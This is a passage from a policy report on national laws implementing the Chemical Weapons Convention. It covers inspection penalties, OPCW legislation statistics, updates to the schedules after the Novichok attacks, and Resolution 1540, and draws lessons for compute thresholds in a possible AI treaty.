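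Owners may withhold consent to an inspection without committing an offence, and the regulations recognise this right even where a facility agreement exists. The penalties apply to people who obstruct an inspection that the Act authorises, for example by locking the gate to inspectors who have a warrant. eCFR's *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements*, the State Department's part of the enforcement rules, forbids anyone to wilfully refuse entry or inspection. The same rules also cover wilful failure to keep records or submit reports.

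The 1998 Act set a maximum civil penalty of $25,000 for obstruction, with each further day counting as a new violation. The maximum for poor records was $5,000. Agencies have since raised both amounts for inflation. Someone who knowingly breaks either rule can also go to prison for up to a year.

These fines are small for a chemical company, and far below the $100,000 civil penalty for a chemical weapons violation. A firm with something serious to hide might well prefer the fine for bad records to declaring it honestly. For gaining entry, the warrant matters more than the fine because officers can carry it out without the owner's consent. But a warrant cannot produce records the firm never kept, so the low penalty for bad records is the weaker part of the scheme. If the missing records concealed a weapon, a prosecutor could add the main offence, but only after the weapon was found.

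### The two limits that Congress added

Congress also wrote two limits into the Act that protect the country as a whole. Section 307 lets the President deny any request to inspect a facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. Section 304 forbids anyone to send a sample taken during an inspection in the United States to a laboratory outside the country.

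There is a reasonable case for both. OPCW inspectors come from many countries, some of which spy on the United States. A plant that makes ink may do secret work for the armed forces in the next building, and an escort cannot always hide what a trained chemist will notice. Samples can also expose a company's trade secrets. The regulations limit what a laboratory may test for, but once a sample is abroad, whoever holds it can run other tests. If the results leak, the company loses the secret, and American courts may have no power over the person responsible.

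Other states have to believe the inspection results. For independent off-site analysis, the OPCW relies on a network of designated laboratories that must keep passing proficiency tests to remain in it. If samples cannot leave the United States, inspectors must use the equipment they bring or a laboratory on American soil. That may be good enough for a routine visit to an ink plant. But in a dispute over whether the United States had broken the Convention, few of its rivals would accept a clean result from an American laboratory.

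The President's power under Section 307 to block an inspection on security grounds is harder to reconcile with the treaty. The OPCW says that states have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, and that only a three-quarters vote of its Executive Council can stop one. The power also applies where inspections matter most, because a state with an illegal programme would regard exposure as a threat to its security. No state has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to decide whether to block one. But other governments cannot assume that the United States would allow one, which may be another reason not to request it.

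The sample bar looks the easier of the two to defend. Congress could have kept most of the bar's benefit by applying it only to routine inspections, where the stakes are lower and inspectors are checking for a short list of substances. An AI treaty would face a harder version of the same question, because a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is the product itself, while a vial of ink reveals only part of a recipe.

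The Act's critics feared that other countries would copy these limits. India is an obvious test because it passed its law in 2000, two years after the American one. The Indian Parliament gave large parts of the Convention legal force by reprinting them in a schedule to the statute. *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, published by India's National Authority (NACWC), includes the treaty's articles on chemical weapons and the factories that made them. Those articles require access for on-site inspection and contain neither a power to refuse nor a ban on exporting samples.

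That is weak evidence in either direction. India could have put such a limit in the body of its Act or in its instructions to the officials who receive inspectors, and articles about weapons stockpiles are a poor guide to how it treats an ink factory. The critics' fear was sensible, but nothing in the Indian schedule suggests that India followed the American example.

### How Britain does it

Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996, before the Convention entered into force. The Act requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to give the government information when it asks, and to let OPCW inspectors in. A minister authorises each inspection, which gives inspectors the right to enter, so the government does not need a judge's approval first.

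The law also obliges the minister to report to Parliament every year. The latest report, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), shows how much work the system involves in a country with a mid-sized chemical industry. The National Authority, which is part of that department, deals with about 350 organisations a year. In 2025 they sent in these declarations about their activities in 2024:

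| Type of declaration | Organisations declaring in 2025 | OPCW inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Schedule 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Schedule 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other organic chemicals | 66 | 3 |
| Smaller amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, reported to the OPCW as national totals | 253 | Not applicable |

A fifth inspection was of the site where Britain stores and destroys old chemical weapons. That site and the Schedule 1 facility are both at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, so only three of the year's five inspections were of industry. One of those three included sampling and analysis, as one had the year before. All five ended with no unresolved issues.

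The largest number in the table results from Britain's decision to set no minimum quantity for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so firms also report amounts below the declaration thresholds. Brenholt's British competitor could not avoid reporting by using 900 kilograms of thiodiglycol instead of a tonne. The drawback is a great deal of paperwork about small amounts, from more than three times as many organisations as file the fuller declarations.

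British licensing is also stricter. Anyone who wants to produce, possess or use a Schedule 1 chemical needs a licence, with limited exemptions for safety and medical research. Eleven organisations received one in 2025 for pharmaceutical, medical or research purposes, and two of them were allowed to produce the chemicals. An American laboratory that makes 50 grams a year for medical research needs no approval from BIS and files no production declaration. The British rule is safer for chemicals that are lethal in tiny amounts, and with only eleven licence holders it is unlikely to be a great burden.

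The tables in the British report go back to 1997 and show the declared industry shrinking. The number of organisations declaring production of other organic chemicals fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025, and the number declaring Schedule 3 chemicals fell from 14 to none. Inspections have also shifted towards other organic chemical plants, which received no visits in Britain until 2003 but have received 93 since, more than any other category.

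### How many inspections the OPCW carries out

Between the Convention's entry into force and the end of August 2025, the OPCW carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 States Parties, an average of roughly 173 a year. The annual programme later rose to 241 inspections but has since fallen below that level. In March 2026 Britain's representative told the OPCW's Executive Council that his government supported "restoring 241 industry inspections" (Rampling, in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

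Money seems to be a large part of the reason. Rampling cited the number while asking for the OPCW to have proper resources, and in the same sentence he supported a bigger regular budget for its work in Syria. The OPCW is searching there for the remains of the Assad government's chemical weapons programme, and it set up a new office for such missions in June 2025. This work may leave its small inspectorate with fewer people and less money to inspect ink factories.

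The Covid-19 pandemic also interrupted inspections. Britain received nine in 2019, including inspections of old chemical weapons, and two in 2020. It received ten in 2024 and five in 2025. One country's figures vary too much from year to year to show a worldwide trend, but these do show that Britain receives few inspections even in years without a pandemic.

When the OPCW makes fewer visits, more of the checking falls to governments. An act of Congress and BIS regulations require American plants to keep the records behind their declarations and let BIS copy them on request. Without that legal duty, officials could not check those records for false figures in years when no OPCW inspector visits.

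## How many states have passed the required chemical weapons laws, and what is missing?

In October 2003, more than six years after the Convention entered into force, only about a third of its members said they had laws covering all its main requirements. About 60 per cent had told the OPCW what laws they had passed, although Article VII requires every member to do so. The OPCW could not tell whether the others had no laws or had not reported them.

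That month the Conference of the States Parties, the meeting of all the Convention's members, adopted an action plan to deal with both problems. It asked every state to send the full text of its implementing legislation, and asked states to help each other with the work. The Conference repeated its call for such help in 2004, 2005, 2007, 2008 and 2009. In 2009 it also invited the OPCW's staff to report on progress every year, and since 2013 the staff have measured that progress against the seven initial measures.

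### The count in July 2025

By 31 July 2025, 166 of the 193 States Parties had reported an implementing law to the OPCW. The law covered all seven initial measures in 130 states and some of them in 36. The other 27 had either reported that they had no law yet or had not reported whether they had one.

Two thirds of the members report full coverage, up from one third in 2003. The OPCW changed its criteria in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the improvement is probably real.

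The 27 include Jamaica, Kenya, Libya, Syria and Tanzania. None joined recently. Syria, the newest member among them, joined in October 2013, while Equatorial Guinea, Eswatini, Kenya, Niger and Papua New Guinea have been members since the Convention took effect.

| Regional group | States Parties | All initial measures | Some | No law reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 11 | 16 |
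| Asia | 56 | 38 | 11 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 26 | 3 | 0 |

Africa has 16 of the 27 states with no reported law, and 27 of the 63 without full coverage. Poverty can explain only part of these gaps. Burundi, Liberia and Yemen report full coverage despite being poor, while the small, rich states of Andorra, Iceland and San Marino do not.

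### Which measures are missing

The table shows where the laws fall short by giving the number of states that report having each measure in full. For most measures, a few more states report having them in part.

| Measure | Who must have it | States reporting it in full |
|---|---|---|
| National Authority | All | 192 |
| Ban on the acts in Article I | All | 153 |
| Penalties for those acts | All | 150 |
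| Definition of a chemical weapon | All | 148 |
| Power to issue regulations | All | 142 |
| Definition of the permitted purposes | All | 139 |
| Reports on imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals | All | 133 |
| Reach to nationals abroad | All | 132 |
| Protection of confidential information | States with declarable plants | 127 |
| Inspectors' access | States with declarable plants | 118 |
| Declarations from other organic chemical plants | States with declarable plants | 118 |
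| Licensing of Schedule 1 facilities | States with declarable plants | 114 |

Every state party except Somalia has a National Authority, probably because governments can usually name an office to fill the role without asking parliament.

The ban itself is also fairly common. Twenty-three states report a complete ban on the acts in Article I but lack something else that the OPCW checks. At least three states report the ban without complete penalties.

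At least nine states fully define a chemical weapon but do not define the permitted purposes. The general purpose criterion needs both definitions. The gap was much wider in 2013, when 123 states had the first definition and only 96 had the second.

The initial measure that states most often lack is a rule applying their chemical weapons laws to nationals abroad. Sixty-one states have no complete rule, though nine of them have a partial one. The number of states with such a rule rose only from 122 in 2013 to 132 in 2025, while the number with the power to issue regulations rose from 95 to 142.

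The lack of this same rule on nationals abroad accounts for much of the shortfall in the overall count. If every state credited with full coverage has the rule, only two of the 63 states without full coverage have it. In that case, at least 21 of the 23 states that ban chemical weapons but lack other required measures do not have a complete rule on their nationals abroad. Their parliaments could add one with a short amendment on jurisdiction, although some would still have other gaps to close.

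### Why 118 does not mean that 75 states are in breach

118 states report a complete legal basis for OPCW inspectors' access to plants, and 12 of the other 75 report a partial one. Those 75 states are not necessarily breaking the Convention, because the OPCW requires this measure only of states with declarable plants, and many of the 75 may have none.

The 118 are also a mixed group. Some states have adopted additional measures without reporting any declarable plants, while others have declarable plants but have not yet reported additional measures. The real shortfall is the number of states that have such plants but have not given inspectors a right of access, and the OPCW's overview does not give that number.

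A state without declarable plants might still need the power one day for a challenge inspection, though so far that need is theoretical.

The figures for additional measures also contradict one another. The OPCW counts 126 states with at least one additional measure, but it lists 127 with complete rules on confidentiality and 159 with rules for plants' initial declarations. Neither number should exceed 126. In 2013, the figure for initial declarations was even higher, at 177, though only 142 states reported any implementing law at all. That figure may have included states that had submitted their declarations, whether or not a law required firms to supply the information. The OPCW acknowledges the remaining discrepancies and says it is still working with governments to resolve them. Until it does, the figures for initial measures are more reliable than those for additional ones.

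### How the OPCW arrives at these numbers

Most of the information comes from governments. On 17 March 2025 the OPCW sent all States Parties a diplomatic note with tables to fill in, and 136 replied by the end of July, the second-highest number ever after 140 the year before. When a state does not reply, the OPCW generally repeats the status it recorded earlier.

The OPCW lists the year of each state's last update, and for ten of the 130 states with full coverage, that year is before 2020. The last updates for the Comoros, Kiribati, Lesotho and Niue were made between 2010 and 2012, before the States Parties had agreed on the seven measures that these countries are said to meet. OPCW staff may have checked the older documents against the new list, but the entries still rest on information more than a decade old. Equatorial Guinea's last update was in 2007, and its entry still reads "Draft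 legislation under development and consideration."

The 27 states without a reported law most need to reply, but only nine did so in 2025, compared with about three quarters of the others. Some of the 18 states that did not reply could have passed a law without telling the OPCW, but it is more likely that nothing has changed.

Even a government that wants to report its laws accurately may struggle. Several have told the OPCW that they have no full overview of their own chemical weapons laws, often because other ministries change rules without telling the National Authority. In 2025 some governments reported weaker laws than they had previously, and some of these corrected their answers when the OPCW asked. The OPCW attributes such reversals partly to poor record-keeping. An online form, in use since 2020, lets officials see their predecessors' answers, but only 40 per cent of replies in 2025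 came through it.

The OPCW checks some of this itself. By July 2025, 159 states had given it the text of at least some of their measures, so at least seven of the 166 states reporting a law had supplied no text. Where a state has put its ban in a general penal code without definitions, OPCW staff ask how its courts treat terms from international agreements, and then decide how to classify it. This seems sensible, since a rigid test would fail countries whose law works well, but it makes the count depend partly on the staff's judgment.

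Even an accurate entry shows only that certain provisions exist, not whether the police know about the offence or whether the National Authority has enough staff to check a declaration. A state can also keep its "full coverage" status without having updated its law to include the 2019 changes to Schedule 1.

### How long would the rest take?

In 2013, 107 states had laws covering all the initial measures. By 2025, 130 did, a gain of 23, or about two a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 states would need about 33 more years, until 2058. Progress was faster in the first sixteen years or so after the Convention entered into force, averaging more than six states a year.

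The 33 years illustrate how slow the process has become, but they are not a reliable forecast. The states still on the list may differ from those that have left it. Governments that found it easy to pass a law have mostly done so, which suggests that the pace could fall further. On the other hand, 25 of the 27 states without a reported law have told the OPCW of a draft, and the pace could rise considerably if a few parliaments voted in the same year. Drafts are weak evidence, though, since the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have dropped theirs and are starting again.

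The count can also rise without any parliament passing a law. Between 2024 and 2025 it went up by two, apparently because the OPCW reclassified the Philippines and Samoa after reviewing their latest submissions and existing legal frameworks. The OPCW does not mention a new act in either country that year. The number of governments answering the questionnaire rose from 53 in 2014 to 136 in 2025, so better reporting may explain some of the earlier gains too. If so, parliaments have been passing laws more slowly than two a year.

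New members also affect the total. Angola, Myanmar, the State of Palestine and Syria have joined since the 2013 count, and none of them has full coverage yet.

The number of states with no reported law fell from 47 in 2013 to 27 in 2025. At that rate it would reach zero in about 16 years, but many of those states would then have only a partial law. The number with partial laws has hardly changed, from 35 to 36 over the same period, because about as many states have entered that group as have left it. If an AI treaty worked only once every member had a complete law, it could take a very long time to work.

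### Why governments delay

The OPCW gives several reasons why states have not passed the required laws, and few of them involve open opposition. Some governments put more pressing business first. In others, an election brings in new ministers, and officials have to explain the Convention to them from the beginning. Ministries may disagree about the draft or fail to coordinate, and some do not know how a bill gets adopted. Staff leave without handing over their files. A few countries say they have nobody with the expertise to write the bill.

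These reasons come from the OPCW and from the governments concerned, which may blame staff turnover rather than admit a lack of interest. Iceland and San Marino, for example, have drafted their laws but not yet completed them. The OPCW says the remaining Western states find it hard to make this legislation a priority, and it does not mention a lack of money or lawyers.

A country with no chemical plants may understandably give the law low priority. Its parliament would spend time on a crime that may never happen there, and much of the benefit would go to other countries, which could extradite suspects more easily and worry less about shipments through its ports. The OPCW also encounters misconceptions about whether such countries need a law. At a conference for African states in April 2025, OPCW staff used role play to show delegates why prosecutors need the legislation, so that the delegates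 could argue for it at home.

### What help the OPCW offers

The OPCW will review a draft law clause by clause for any state that asks. In the year to July 2025, it did this for six states, checking drafts and existing laws against the Convention and the list of initial measures. It also answered questions about drafts from two states. It held a forum for Namibia and Sao Tome and Principe, where its lawyers reviewed the gaps with national officials and agreed on next steps.

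Other help targets politicians. Through its Influential Visitors Programme, the OPCW invites senior figures from states that are close to passing a law. In July 2025 a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, came to The Hague to discuss its bill and present a plan for getting it adopted. This seems a good use of a small budget, because drafting experts can do little if a bill is finished but nobody will put it to a vote.

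National Authorities also help each other. India has exchanged visits with Kenya, Malaysia with Sri Lanka, and the United States with Guatemala. Twenty-three states attended the African conference, and the OPCW planned similar meetings for Asia in 2025 and for Latin America and the Caribbean in 2026.

It is hard to say how much outside help matters. Samoa moved to full coverage after the OPCW increased its contact with Pacific states, and the OPCW says that contact led Samoa to send in an update. But help goes to states that ask for it, and those states might have acted anyway. The pace of legislation since 2013 suggests that outside help has not been enough to overcome domestic delays.

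In November 2026 a budget shortfall put the OPCW's help with national laws in doubt. Its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that a quarter of its annual budget of $91 million was missing, as The Times of Israel reported in *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Greg Koblentz, an American weapons expert, said that by October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of the €17 million it owed for the year. The Russian state news agency TASS reported in *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) that Dallafior had asked every OPCW division to pause operational activities from December 1 while they revised their plans for 2027. Her email to staff listed capacity-building among these activities, and capacity-building probably includes much of the work on national laws.

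### Has any state faced a formal consequence?

No State Party appears to have faced a formal penalty for lacking an implementing law, although the Convention allows one. If a state fails to correct a compliance problem after the Executive Council asks it to, the Conference can restrict or suspend its rights.

Members have used that power against Syria, but for a much graver breach. They took away its voting rights in 2021 after investigators found that its forces had repeatedly used poison gas, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). They restored those rights in July 2026, citing changed circumstances since the Assad government fell. The Director-General at the time, Fernando Arias, pointed to Syria's cooperation with the OPCW, as Hiru News reported in *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). A year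 earlier, the OPCW's list still showed only a draft implementing law for Syria. The lack of a law seems to have played little or no part in either decision.

National laws also receive much less attention than Syria's weapons programme. OPCW staff must report to the Executive Council every month on the elimination of that programme, and those reports also go to the UN Security Council (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026). Staff publish their overview of national laws once a year. Between these overviews, a diplomat from a member state raises the subject with the Executive Council. Sandra Rodríguez of Peru did this at the July 2025 session (OPCW, 2025).

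The pressure on a state without a law consists of reminders, offers of help and an entry in a public table. That looks weak for a duty that has been binding for 28 years, and one could argue that the Conference should suspend the voting rights of at least a few of the states furthest behind.

But a suspension would not give a government more lawyers, and it might make the OPCW's information worse. The count relies on governments admitting what they lack. If a state could lose its vote for answering honestly, its officials would have good reason to claim full coverage or to ignore the questionnaire, which two thirds of the states without a reported law already do. The Conference could instead attach a mild penalty to not replying. Almost any government can fill in a form, even if its parliament takes years to pass a bill, and the OPCW would at least learn which of its old entries are still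 true.

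## What happens to national laws when the treaty's technical limits change?

The Convention's Schedule 1, its list of the most dangerous chemicals, stayed the same for more than twenty years. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok, one of the nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. That June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed herself with Novichok from a discarded perfume bottle and died nine days later (Costanzi and Koblentz 2020, *Updating the CWC*).

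The schedules did not list any Novichok. The attack still counted as a use of a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, but the strict rules on licences, declarations and shipments did not apply to a laboratory that made a Novichok and claimed a peaceful purpose.

### How the treaty changed in twenty months

Changing the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention is slow. Under Article XV, at least a third of the members must first support holding an Amendment Conference. A single vote against the amendment there defeats it. If it passes, every state that voted in favour must then ratify it.

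The lists of chemicals can be changed without the special conference or ratification. A member sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who evaluates it, and the Executive Council then makes a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no state objects within 90 days, it passes. If one does object, the regular Conference of the States Parties decides. The change normally binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval, including members that opposed it or whose parliaments never discussed it.

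The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1(A) on 16 October 2018 (Government of Canada, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2021). The Executive Council backed the proposal on 14 January 2019 (Sanders-Zakre, *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*, 2019). The Conference approved it on 27 November after "months of wrangling" (Arms Control Today, *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*), and adopted a separate Russian proposal at the same session. The two decisions added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, and took effect for all States Parties on 7 June 2020.

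That was just under twenty months after the first proposal. The Convention took more than four years to go from signature to entry into force. But a gap in the new list soon showed. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with what seems to have been a Novichok from a branch the new entries do not cover.

### The lag at home

The change bound governments in June 2020, but it binds laboratories and firms only through national law. According to the OPCW, by July 2025, 82 of the 193 States Parties had the new entries in their law or needed no action, and 12 were still amending their laws. The other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW whether they had.

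| Regional group | In place, or no action needed | Amending | Not done, or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 13 | 1 | 38 |
| Asia | 19 | 5 | 32 |
| Eastern Europe | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 17 | 0 | 16 |
| Western Europe and others | 21 | 2 | 6 |

The last column includes some governments that have left an old list in force and others that may have updated theirs, or never needed to, and not reported it. The OPCW does not give a number for either group. The 99 also include all 27 states with no reported implementing law, which had no list to update. The remaining 72 have at least a partial law, so the OPCW can confirm the new entries in only about half of the 166 states that report a law.

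Even in Eastern Europe, where all 23 states report having all the initial measures, only 12 are known to have the 2019 changes in place.

Some governments acted on time. Singapore issued an order on 6 May 2020 and India issued a notification a week later, both effective on 7 June, according to the regulatory news service Enviliance (*Singapore adds new substances covered by Chemical Weapons Prohibition Act*, 2020; *India publishes notification to add toxic chemicals*, 2020).

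The United States had helped to propose the change, but it updated its industry rules seven months late, on 7 January 2021. BIS had to amend two sets of regulations because both contain copies of Schedule 1, according to the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). Industry does not seem to have caused the delay. When the Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it required a report on the likely effect on American firms of any proposed addition to the schedules, so BIS asked for public comments in August 2019. It received none, and it believed that few, if any, commercial plants in the country made the chemicals.

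In the autumn of 2020, an American laboratory could apparently have started making more than 100 grams of a newly listed agent for medical research without giving BIS the usual 200 days' notice. Canada, which had also proposed the change, may have been even later to apply it. Its government says the change came into force for Canada on 5 February 2021, although the Convention had bound every member to it since June 2020.

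### Four ways to put the list into national law

How much work a change creates depends on how a country's law refers to the schedules. After the 2019 decisions, OPCW staff reviewed national laws and draft laws and found at least four ways of referring to them.

| Where the national law puts the list | Who must act when the treaty's list changes |
|---|---|
| In a copy attached to the implementing act | Parliament, unless the act lets a minister amend the copy |
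| In a copy attached to regulations or administrative directives | A minister or agency |
| In a national control list of chemicals or dual-use goods (goods with civilian and military uses) | The ministry that keeps the list |
| In the Convention itself, to which the law refers directly | Nobody, if the reference covers later changes |

When a national law copies the treaty's list, the copy has to be amended separately each time the treaty's list changes. A Hungarian bill reprinted the new entries in an annex (Hungarian Parliament, 2020). Singapore's list is also attached to an act, but an order was enough to change it. China's industry ministry published a revised control list for comment in January 2020, five months before the treaty change took effect (ChemLinked, 2020).

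A country may also have several lists to keep up to date. After Australia amended its customs import rules, officials checked that the defence export list covered the new chemicals (DFAT's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*).

Only a law that refers directly to the treaty's Annex can update automatically, and even then it depends on the wording. Kiribati's act defines the Convention to include any changes to its annexes that become binding on the country "from time to time", so the Novichok entries became part of Kiribati's law without a vote or a ministerial signature. A static reference, to the Annex as it stood on a given date, leaves the old list in force until somebody amends the law. If an act mentions the Annex without saying which version it means, a court has to decide, and a defendant will naturally argue for the older one.

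Canada's government seems to have wanted to avoid repeated amendments. In March 2020 it introduced a bill that it said would keep Canadian implementation "constantly up to date", according to WorldECR (2020), a trade journal on export controls.

### Should a criminal offence update itself?

Automatic updating is convenient, but it is in tension with two principles of criminal law. The first is that people should be able to find out what is a crime before they act. Kiribati's act includes a copy of the Convention, but a chemist who relied on the original printed text would not find any Novichok agents in it. The second is that elected legislators should decide what people can go to prison for. Automatic updating lets diplomats in The Hague widen an offence, and a government can agree there to a change that its own parliament might have refused.

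Defenders of automatic updating usually reply that parliament has already made the important decisions. It created the offence, set the penalty and chose to follow the treaty's list, and it can repeal any of these. Only a technical detail changes afterwards, much as when a minister adds a substance to a list of illegal drugs. The Convention also normally gives 180 days' notice, and the few people who work with nerve agents can reasonably be expected to check the list.

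The reply is mostly convincing for chemicals, where changes are rare, come with months of warning, and affect hardly anyone. It is weaker on accountability, because a state can be bound by a change it opposed. A legislature could answer much of the objection by letting new licensing and reporting duties take effect immediately, but allowing prison sentences only after the government has published the change domestically.

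### Compute thresholds need changing more often

A compute threshold written into a treaty raises the same drafting problem, and it would go out of date much faster than a list of nerve agents, whose toxicity does not change. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can get a more capable model from the same amount of computation as algorithms and training data improve. A fixed limit on computation therefore permits more capable models every year.

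Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halves each year. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then have to fall to 1.25 × 10²³ after three years to cap capability at the same level. A country whose limit was seven months out of date, as the American chemical regulations were, would allow training runs about 1.5 times too large. A limit five years out of date would be 32 times too high. The real rate is uncertain and could be faster.

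An outdated chemical list also does less harm than an outdated compute limit, because the general purpose criterion still covers whatever the list omits. A compute limit has no similar provision behind it unless the treaty also bans developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that ban would bring back the problem of proving purpose.

### What a thirty-day emergency change would do

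*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and let an international agency revise that limit. If waiting would pose a security risk, the agency's head could change the limit immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of the agency's Executive Council approved it.

According to the draft's commentary, world leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power, while the experts may doubt that politicians can settle technical questions quickly enough. Scher and colleagues keep the thirty-day power but give every Council member a veto over any extension. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so either could end the change after thirty days.

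Countries would not have 180 days to update their laws. For example, a hypothetical AI developer, Marrowby, might have approval for a training run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP from 5 to 25 March. On 1 March, the agency's head halves the limit to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, but Marrowby goes ahead anyway. Whether a prosecutor can charge the company depends on where its country's law records the limit.

If the old limit is written into the act, the prosecutor can do nothing, because Marrowby's run is legal under national law. The state breaks the treaty by permitting it. Parliament is unlikely to amend the act within thirty days, and a later amendment could not fairly punish what Marrowby had already done.

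If the limit is in regulations, a minister may be able to change it in time, provided the act allows this without a long consultation. Suppose the new regulation takes effect on 15 March, when Marrowby has used 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The prosecutor cannot charge the company for anything it did before that date. But at a steady pace the run passes the new limit on 17 March, and the prosecutor can charge the company for exceeding it. The case would be harder if the run had already passed the limit by 15 March. The regulation would need to specify whether continuing such a run is an offence.

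If a national control list covers AI chips, the prosecutor could charge a dealer who exported them without a licence. The prosecutor could not use the list against Marrowby's domestic training run unless the training offence referred to it, and even then the ministry would have to update the list first.

A static reference to the treaty would help the prosecutor no more than a number written into the act. An automatic reference could make the lower limit binding on 1 March, before Marrowby starts, so the prosecutor could charge the company as soon as it passed 5 × 10²³ FLOP. However, wording copied from Kiribati's act might not be enough. It covers amendments to the Convention and its annexes, and Marrowby's lawyers would argue that a temporary decision by one official is not an amendment. They would also ask how their client was supposed to know about the decision. If the agency had told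 only governments, a court might well refuse to convict.

If the Council rejects the change and the limit returns to 10²⁴ FLOP, developers who broke the stricter limit during the thirty days might escape punishment, because many legal systems give a defendant the benefit of a later, milder law. Some make an exception for rules that were temporary from the start. An implementing act could state that offences committed during the thirty days remain punishable. Otherwise, a developer might break the limit in the hope that the Council would overrule the agency's head. But prison would be a harsh penalty for breaking a limit that the Council thought unjustified, and a fine would probably be enough.

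A better approach for known developers would be to make it a crime to disobey an order to stop. Parliament would set the offence and the penalty in advance. When the limit changed, a national regulator would serve the order on Marrowby the same day, and the company could not claim ignorance. But the regulator cannot serve an order on a developer it does not know about. To prosecute a secret training run discovered later, the prosecutor would still need a limit that was already binding when the run took place.

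## How did Resolution 1540 bind states that had signed nothing, and how far have they complied?

A state outside the Chemical Weapons Convention has no duty under it to punish anybody. If Brenholt's plant stood in such a country, the firm could sell gas to a militia without putting its government in breach of the treaty. Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, addressed that gap with an order to every UN member. The order applied at once to Syria, Angola and Myanmar, which did not join the Convention until 2013 or later.

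These states had signed the UN Charter, in which members agree that the Security Council acts on their behalf in keeping international peace. Chapter VII lets the Council decide how to respond to a threat to the peace. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) explain in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Chatham House briefing paper, that decisions under that chapter bind all members and override their other international obligations. The Council therefore began Resolution 1540 by declaring that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens peace, then gave states their orders.

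### What the Council ordered

The resolution takes up little more than a page in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Its main orders begin with "Decides" and set out what all states "shall" do. Other paragraphs only "call upon" states to act, which lets them decline.

The Council ordered states not to give any support to non-state actors that try to obtain or use the weapons. It also ordered them to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that forbid any non-state actor to manufacture, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use the weapons or their means of delivery. The laws must cover attempts, accomplices, and people who assist or finance these acts.

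The longest order concerns materials. States must account for them, secure them in production, use, storage and transport, and protect them physically. They must police their borders against smuggling and illegal brokering. They must also control exports, re-exports and goods passing through their territory, check who the end users are, and control the financing and transport that support this trade.

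A footnote defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities the resolution covers. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that this includes ordinary companies. The definition covers a terrorist group, but also a haulier that carries chemical weapons without the government's permission, and it would cover Brenholt when it sold the cylinders. The duty to control materials is wider still, because it applies even when the state itself holds them.

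If Brenholt's country is outside the Convention, the resolution still requires its laws to forbid the sale, the freight agent's part in it and any loan knowingly made to pay for the cylinders. The sales manager must also be liable if the police stop the lorry before it arrives. These requirements go a little beyond the Convention, which does not name transport or finance, though both could count as assistance.

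But the footnote defines only non-state actors, means of delivery and related materials, not chemical weapons. A state outside the Convention could therefore pass a law covering only shells and bombs and claim to have obeyed the Council, and the sales manager's lawyer could again make the argument about the waterworks label. The resolution also omits the Convention's rule on nationals abroad, so such a state need not punish the Brenholt engineer who helps an armed group in another state.

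Earlier drafts of Resolution 1540 defined means of delivery as missiles and other unmanned systems "intended" to deliver the weapons. The final text changed this to "specially designed" so that states would not hamper legitimate trade in missiles and drones. On Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst's reading, the definition also covers a system that someone has modified for the purpose. A militia that buys a crop-spraying drone therefore has no forbidden means of delivery until it modifies the drone, whatever it plans to do with it. Pakistan asked who would judge what a system was designed for, and the resolution does not specify who would.

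The resolution defines "related materials" as those that are covered by treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists and could be used to make or use the weapons. It is debatable whether chlorine qualifies, since it is on none of the Convention's schedules. A cautious government would add chlorine to its own control list, but the resolution only calls on states to develop such lists "when necessary".

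| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | States that join | Every UN member |
| Weapons | Chemical | Nuclear, chemical and biological, with their means of delivery |
| Definition of a chemical weapon | General purpose criterion | None |
| Nationals abroad | Penal law must extend to them | Not mentioned |
| Trade | Limits on scheduled chemicals | Controls on exports, transit, brokering, finance and end users |
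| Reports | Yearly declarations on plants and chemicals | A first report on laws and other steps, which the Council "calls upon" states to send |
| International inspection | Routine and challenge inspections | None |
| Penalty for a state that fails to legislate | Possible loss of rights in the OPCW | None |

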